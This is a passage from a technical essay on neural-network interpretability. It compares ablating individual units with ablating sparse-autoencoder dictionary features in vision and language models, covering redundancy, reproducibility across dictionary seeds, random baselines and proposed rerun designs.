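Other evidence is consistent with version 1, but it has the problem of unequal removals. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared the units of AlexNet with the principal components of its activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they account for. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components lowered ImageNet accuracy more than removing the highest-variance units did.

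By definition, the top principal components capture at least as much variance as any other set of directions of the same size. Removing them therefore takes away at least as much variance as removing the same number of units, and usually more, so we would expect more damage from this alone. Unlike dictionary features, principal components are not chosen so that only a few are active on each image, and Dey and colleagues did not pair them with particular units. Their result shows that a few well-chosen directions can account for more of a layer's effect than the same number of units, but it does not settle whether a typical dictionary feature matters more than the unit it is paired with.

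### Axis alignment and recognition

If ResNet50 spreads its features over more units than VGG16 does, we might expect dictionary features to have a larger advantage in ResNet50. Colin and colleagues found an average axis alignment of 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, where 1 means a single unit. The difference was statistically significant (z = 6.01, p < 0.001). In a layer of 512 units, these scores correspond to about 195 and 166 equally weighted units, so the dictionary features were not near copies of single units.

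But the importance results do not follow the expected pattern, because the significant advantage for dictionary features was in VGG16, the network with the more closely aligned directions. Two networks are too few to establish a relationship either way, and the effects may not differ between them.

Version 2 interprets the lower alignment as a sign of greater superposition in ResNet50. Colin and colleagues published the journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and its abstract more cautiously describes ResNet50's representations as "potentially more superposed". The caution is justified because the earlier two-unit example had mixed units without superposition.

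In tests with the stricter control for image category, people picked the image that matched a set of examples 85.1% of the time for dictionary features and 76.2% for units in ResNet50. In VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. These tests measured how well people recognize what a feature or unit responds to, which is separate from how much the network relies on it. Dictionary features had the larger advantage in recognition in ResNet50, where the difference in importance was not significant.

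### Limits of the design

Both networks are convolutional and use ReLUs, so the results are weak evidence about vision transformers. In a follow-up from the same group, *Capability != Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements on about 6,000 SAE features from six vision transformers. One test measures whether people can predict where a feature is active and the other whether they can describe what it represents, but neither measures whether the network uses the feature.

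The dictionaries are a more important limitation. Each one is learned from a layer's activations on only 300 images that strongly activate one unit, so it finds patterns that distinguish those images from each other. If every image contains a dog's nose, the nose may be spread across several directions or combined with other things the images share. A dictionary learned from a broad collection of images would probably contain different directions, perhaps including one for noses in general. Colin and colleagues defend their approach as a fair way to match elements one to one, and recommend that future work on interpretability learn dictionaries from full layer activations. This would also help studies of reliance, but each feature would no longer come paired with a unit for comparison.

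Each unit and each feature has its own top images, so a difference between their scores may also partly reflect the choice of images. For example, a feature may have larger contributions simply because it is most active on images that the network classifies with very high logits.

The importance score has a sign, so effects in opposite directions on different images can cancel in the average. Averaging the absolute scores as well would reveal such cases.

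### A rerun that could settle the discrepancy

The most useful rerun would keep the units, features and images fixed and change only the importance measure. It should start with the original 80 ResNet50 pairs, including the two missing from the published test, and record the direction chosen for each unit. For every image, the experimenter would compute both the logit drop from zeroing and Gradient×Input, for the same class and summed over all positions. Both scores would then be in logits and directly comparable.

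The experimenter should remove a feature by subtracting its contribution from the original activations, which keeps reconstruction error out of the result. The experimenter should also remove increasing fractions of each unit's activation and each feature's contribution, such as 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%. At 1%, the drop multiplied by 100 should nearly equal Gradient×Input. If it does not, there is probably a mistake in the code or in how the scores are summed. Larger fractions will show where the two measures begin to differ, and whether they differ more for features than for units.

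The main analysis should directly test the disagreement between the two measures. For each pair, the experimenter would subtract the feature's advantage under Gradient×Input from its advantage under ablation. If the mean difference is clearly above zero, the change of measure explains at least part of the discrepancy. Finding a significant advantage under one measure but not the other would not be enough, because the p-values could fall on either side of 0.05 even if the measures hardly differ.

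Both versions' statistical tests should then be applied to the same scores, with separate results for each layer group. The table shows how to interpret the main outcomes when both measures use version 2's paired test.

| Zeroing | Gradient×Input | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Features matter more | Equivalent within the margin | The measure changed the answer |
| Equivalent within the margin | Equivalent within the margin | Version 1's result came from its test, its sample or the way it removed features |
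| Features matter more, mainly in deep layers | Features matter more, mainly in deep layers | Version 2's pooled test hid the difference |

A result of "equivalent" in the table requires a margin chosen before the experiment, such as 10% of the average unit's importance, and more pairs. If the true difference is zero and the margin is 0.2 standard deviations, an equivalence test needs about 215 pairs for an 80% chance of success. Testing each unit and feature on 300 images at four removal sizes would then take about 516,000 forward passes per network, roughly ten runs through the ImageNet validation set.

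Experimenters testing the larger sample should learn the dictionaries on one set of images and test them on another. They should report every comparison twice, once on the images that most activate each unit or feature and once on a shared set, such as the combined top images of the unit and its feature. If the features matter more only on their own top images, their advantage comes at least partly from the choice of images. The experimenters should also repeat the ablation with changes of equal length for units and features, to measure how much of any advantage comes from removing more of the activation.

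## Missed reliance, and results that depend on the dictionary

Tests that remove one feature at a time can miss features that the network uses. Other units may carry the same information, later layers may compensate for the loss, or the dictionary may have split the feature into several. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds may also contain different features, so a measured effect may be specific to one training run of the dictionary rather than a property of the network.

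### Copies and backups

Suppose a logit equals the larger of two units' activations, and both activations are 4. As with fur and whiskers in the earlier cat example, removing either one alone leaves the logit at 4, while removing both lowers it to 0. The table compares these duplicates with other ways two units can produce a logit. The excess is the drop from removing both units minus the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

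| How the units produce the logit | Activations | Logit | Drop without unit 1 | Drop without unit 2 | Drop without both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Sum, with unit 2 as a backup | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, unit 2 is in a later layer and computes max(0, 4 − a1), so it stays at zero while unit 1 is active. Removing unit 1 activates unit 2, which restores the whole logit. A positive excess means one unit can replace the other, and a negative excess means the logit requires both.

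Duplicates and backups produce identical drops, but the experimenter can tell them apart by removing unit 1 while holding unit 2 at its value from the intact run. If unit 2 is a duplicate, it stays at 4 and keeps the logit at 4. If it is a backup, it stays at 0 and the logit falls to 0.

Gradient×Input can detect one of two near-duplicate units. Suppose the logit rises one-for-one with the larger of two activations, 4.1 for unit 1 and 4 for unit 2. Removing unit 1 lowers the logit by only 0.1, but Gradient×Input gives unit 1 a score of 4.1 and unit 2 a score of zero. A large gradient score with a small ablation effect is therefore sometimes a sign of redundancy rather than an error in the estimate.

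Vision transformers can compensate for an ablated unit even without backup units, because layer normalization rescales each token. In a simplified version that only divides a token by its length, the activations (3, 4) become (0.6, 0.8). If the logit is the sum of the rescaled values, it is 1.4, and the first unit contributes 0.6 of that. Zeroing that unit leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1). The logit therefore falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6, because the rescaling makes up for a third of the loss.

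### Pairs of units in vision networks

There is little direct evidence that later layers of a vision network compensate within a single run. There is better evidence that units can replace each other. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units one at a time and in pairs from a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Its first hidden layer has 20 units. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6, but removing any one of four other units hardly changed it.

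When Meyes and colleagues removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had recognised after either single removal. Of all pairs, units 4 and 16 had the largest joint effect beyond that of their separate removals. This extra effect can also be an improvement, as when removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 for the separate removals.

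Meyes and colleagues interpret the pairs as redundant representations of the same features. That is plausible, but accuracy can show an excess without any redundancy. Suppose the correct digit's logit exceeds the next highest by 3, and two units each contribute 2 to that margin by detecting different strokes. Removing either unit leaves a margin of 1 and the answer unchanged, but removing both makes the other digit's logit higher by 1. The margin drops by 2 for each unit alone and by 4 for both, so it shows no excess. Measuring logits would distinguish this case from true duplicates.

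They also removed groups of filters with similar weights from VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16. In one late layer, removing 25% of the filters did little more damage than removing 10%. They suggest that other filters in the layer, or other layers, may hold the same features. VGG-19 has no shortcuts, so all the information later layers receive from the image must pass through this layer. The remaining filters must therefore have carried most of the information the classifier needed.

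When Meyes and colleagues ablated filters in the two most sensitive layers, retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even with about 80% of a layer's filters removed. Because this recovery required retraining, it does not show that later layers compensated during the original ablation.

### Two results from language models

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) tests a small language model with units built to compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit distinguishes common function words from content words. Removing it changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001, but projecting the corresponding direction out of the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction. Oskin concludes that many units carry the feature, so no single one is necessary.

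The ratio alone does not show how much damage the projection did, because random directions are a weak baseline and the two projections may have removed different amounts of the activation. The result comes from a single-author preprint on an unusual architecture, but the method is useful for any network. If a unit has no effect, the experimenter can remove the direction it represents from the whole layer.

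In the single-author preprint *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small and tested the model on completing sentences with the correct one of two names. After the 15 features most selective for particular names were removed, the model still chose the correct name 98.4% of the time. That name's average lead over the other fell only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits. Munigety attributes the small effect to redundant pathways.

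But each of the 15 features responds mainly to its own name, so most prompts lose little more than one relevant contribution. Removing a single feature lowered the lead by 0.67 logits on average when its name was the answer and had almost no effect otherwise. The typical lead was 3.71 logits, so a loss of 0.67 would rarely change the answer. Testing for redundancy would require choosing one name, such as Mary, and removing everything in the layer that carries it.

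### Split features and joint tests

A dictionary can split one pattern into several features in two ways. Suppose a dog's nose adds 6 to a logit. If three features are active together and each contributes 2, removing one lowers the logit by 2. If instead one feature responds to noses facing left, another to noses facing right and a third to noses seen from the front, removing one lowers the logit by 6 on images it responds to and has no effect on the rest. The average drop over equal numbers of the three kinds of image is again 2. Measuring the drop on each image would distinguish the two cases.

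Joint removal can reveal split features and duplicates, but testing every combination is rarely practical, since a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs. The experimenter can start with units whose activations rise and fall together, or with dictionary features that have similar directions or are active on the same images. This search will miss backups, because a backup is inactive until the first feature is removed. To find backups, the experimenter can record which later activations increase after the first removal, then remove those too. The greedy procedure of Zhou and colleagues also finds some of these combinations.

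For a pattern spread over several directions, the experimenter can remove the whole subspace they span. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span it, the altered activations are

x′ = x − QQᵀx.

Subtracting the projection onto each original direction separately would remove too much wherever the directions overlap. In the earlier dictionary example, the directions were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activations were (2.6, 0.8). The two projections have lengths 2.6 and 2.2, and subtracting both leaves (−1.32, −0.96). The correct result is (0, 0), because the two directions span the whole plane. Removing a larger subspace nearly always does more damage, so the control should be to remove other subspaces with the same number of dimensions, ideally ones whose removal moves the activations a similar distance.

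Retention tests can also reveal a duplicate, because the output remains when the experimenter keeps only that unit. But they miss units that work only together, such as those in the third row of the first table, so the experimenter should run removal and retention tests on the same set of features.

### Repeating the removal with another dictionary

Li tested whether removing a feature affects a vision transformer in the same way as removing the feature's closest counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed. The study is a single-author preprint, but it measures the effect of removal directly, while most research on this question compares only directions or coefficients.

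For each layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each feature was matched with one feature in every other SAE, using the one-to-one pairing that made the matched directions as similar as possible overall. Li then removed a feature from every token and recorded the change δ in all the output tokens. Doing the same with the matched feature gave a second change, δ′. The output error is

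ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where both sums run over the test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25.

If δ′ has the same direction as δ and half its size, the difference between them is half of δ, so ε is exactly 0.25. Two changes of equal size pass when the angle between them is at most about 29 degrees. A match whose removal has no effect scores 1. If the experimenter starts from the feature with the smaller effect, a match with twice the effect in the same direction also scores 1, so the same pair of features can pass or fail depending on which one the experimenter starts from.

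Li sampled 128 features from each SAE, which gave 2,560 matched pairs per setting. SigLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images with text. Two features match closely if the cosine between their directions and the cosine between the encoder weights that compute their coefficients are both above 0.7.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Close matches | Close matches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
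| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 features | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

Only close matches passed, but at DINOv2 layer 6, two in five close matches failed, so similar directions are weak evidence that two removals do the same thing. The low pass rate at this layer does not depend much on the threshold, since only 16% of pairs would pass even with a limit of 0.5.

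Li designed the test on DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised the pass rate to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. A smaller dictionary may give more repeatable results, but it may also combine patterns that a larger one would separate. These SAEs were all trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million DINOv2 tokens, while Stevens and colleagues used 100 million activation vectors. More training data might increase the agreement.

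In each setting, none of the 3,200 pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. This is a weak control because, in a layer of 768 units, even the closest of 6,144 random directions usually has a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature, so subtracting it could remove almost none of that feature's contribution. Shuffling the matches among trained features is a better control because it keeps the learned directions. Li added this control after seeing the main results, and none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed.

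Two features can pass and still matter differently to a class. Suppose δ is (1, 0), δ′ is (1, 0.5) and a class's logit equals the second coordinate. The pair passes with an error of 0.25, but removing the first feature leaves the logit unchanged, while removing the second changes it by 0.5. A pair that fails can also have the same effect on one class. An experimenter who reports logit drops should therefore compare those drops across dictionaries, as well as the changes to the whole output.

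### A cheaper check at the edited layer

Most disagreements are already visible before the later layers run. Li applied the same error formula to the contributions that the two features make at the edited layer. With directions of length one, the error becomes

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients over all tokens, and r is the size of the matched feature's coefficients relative to the first feature's. If two features have identical directions and equally large coefficients, but ρ is only 0.8 because they are active on partly different patches, the error is 0.4 and the pair fails.

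Predictions from this layer error were wrong for 34, 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three settings, or at most 1.3%. Predictions from the cosines of the directions and encoder weights were wrong for 57, 66 and 86. Li devised the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it also did better than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer rule took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers.

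The layer check's accuracy suggests that the disagreement between seeds arises mainly in the dictionaries, because layer error would predict the results poorly if the later layers often turned small differences into large ones. They do so occasionally, as with one pair that had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and still disagreed on a third set of images. The layer check is therefore suitable for screening many matches, but an important claim about one feature still requires running the later layers.

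### Groups of features

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that single features are the wrong thing to compare across seeds, because two dictionaries might describe the same group of patterns with different directions.

This could happen, for example, if one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another has (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). For the activations (1, 3), the first dictionary's contributions are (1, 0) and (0, 3), while the second's are (2.08, 1.56) and (−1.08, 1.44). Each matched pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8, but the layer errors are 3.6 and 0.4, so both pairs fail. However, removing both features subtracts (1, 3) with either dictionary.

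*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this reply in a language model. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in another SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time, but most recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable features, which rarely recurred individually, together spanned a similar space from one seed to another.

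However, that space is very large. Its effective dimension, which counts directions according to how much they contribute, was about 59% to 65% of the layer's. A random subspace with 60% of a layer's dimensions contains, on average, 60% of any vector's squared length, so some agreement between spaces of this size is unavoidable. Removing the whole space would also damage far more than one visual pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how well the directions overlapped but did not test whether removing the matched spaces had the same effect.

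They also removed sets of stable features and sets of unstable ones, with four times as many features in the unstable sets because unstable features were active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed the model's predictions much more. If this also holds in vision, the features that a dictionary learns with one seed but not another may often be the ones that matter least.

Li tested part of the argument on vision transformers by replacing a single match with a combination of features from the second SAE. One method added together as many as eight features, and another used a weighted sum of all of them. The weighted sum raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6, from 1,057 to 1,104 for SigLIP, and from 1,790 to 1,852 for the smaller DINOv2 dictionary. If the second SAE had usually split a feature into several parts, combining the parts should have helped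 more.

This is evidence against simple splitting, but it does not rule out stable groups. In the example with two directions, the two dictionaries span the same plane, but no fixed weights can turn the second dictionary's contributions into the first feature's contribution on every image. A direct test would remove a small group of features from one SAE and its matched group from another, then compute Li's output error for the two groups. The groups should be chosen on separate images and compared with equally large groups of unrelated active features.

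### Random dictionaries as a baseline

Agreement between dictionaries trained with different random seeds does not show that they have found the features the network computes with, because the training method could produce the same error every time. Comparing a trained dictionary with a random one tests how much of a result depends on what the dictionary has learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison on language models. In one baseline, they froze the decoder directions at their random initialization and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The researchers tested whether copying selected features between words could change one fact and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while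 still saying that its people speak French.

On this editing test, where higher scores are better, fully trained SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74. SAEs with frozen random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and those whose directions could move a little scored as high as 0.78. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that we cannot use success at editing to tell learned features from random vectors with good coverage.

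The baseline that matched the trained SAEs was only partly random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn 37 degrees from its starting point, enough to put 36% of its squared length into something learned. Trained directions did better than fully frozen ones, which suggests that learning them helps. The editing test uses a learned mask to select features from a dictionary of 73,728, so random directions can succeed as a group even if none is meaningful on its own. The test is therefore weak evidence about removing a single feature.

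Their experiment on artificial data tests the dictionary more directly, because they knew the true features. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features active much more often than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly those active most often. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions don't match the true features.

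In vision, Li's random decoders also reconstructed the activations fairly well. At DINOv2 layer 6, they left 18.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.5% for trained SAEs, although they used about twice as many active features per token. So a low reconstruction error is a poor reason to trust a removal result. A more useful baseline would repeat the entire reliance test with random directions, choosing features by the same rule and matching the size of their contributions. If removing the random features lowers the logits as much as removing the learned ones, the result does not support the learned directions in particular.

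Another control is to train SAEs on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues (2025) did this with language models and found that the SAEs could still yield plausible interpretations, according to Gerasimov and colleagues. A plausible interpretation of a feature therefore does not show that the network learned to compute it during training.

### Comparing units with features from several dictionaries

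A trained network's units are fixed, so anyone who removes channel 212 from the same copy of ResNet-50, with the same images, output measure and replacement value, should get the same result. A dictionary feature also depends on the dictionary's training images, size, sparsity setting and random seed. Retraining the network changes its units too, but it also changes the network being studied, whereas training a new dictionary changes only how that network is described.

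A comparison between units and features should therefore include several dictionaries. Suppose an experimenter trains five and pairs features from each with the same units. For each dictionary, the experimenter measures how much more the logit falls when the feature is removed than when the unit is removed. The average differences are 0.05, 0.02, −0.01, 0.06 and 0.03. Their mean is 0.03, but the 95% interval across dictionaries runs from about −0.004 to 0.064. One dictionary with many pairs could give a much narrower interval, because it would leave out the variation between dictionaries. The same applies to NMF, whose solutions are not unique either.

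Restricting the comparison to features that recur in every dictionary would make individual results more repeatable, but it could bias the comparison towards dictionary features. At DINOv2 layer 6, only 50 of Li's 640 sampled features passed along with their matches in all four other SAEs. In each of the five SAEs, those features reconstructed more of the layer's variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. They may have larger effects simply because they contribute more to the activations, so the experimenter would need to compare them with units that also account for an unusually large share of the variance.
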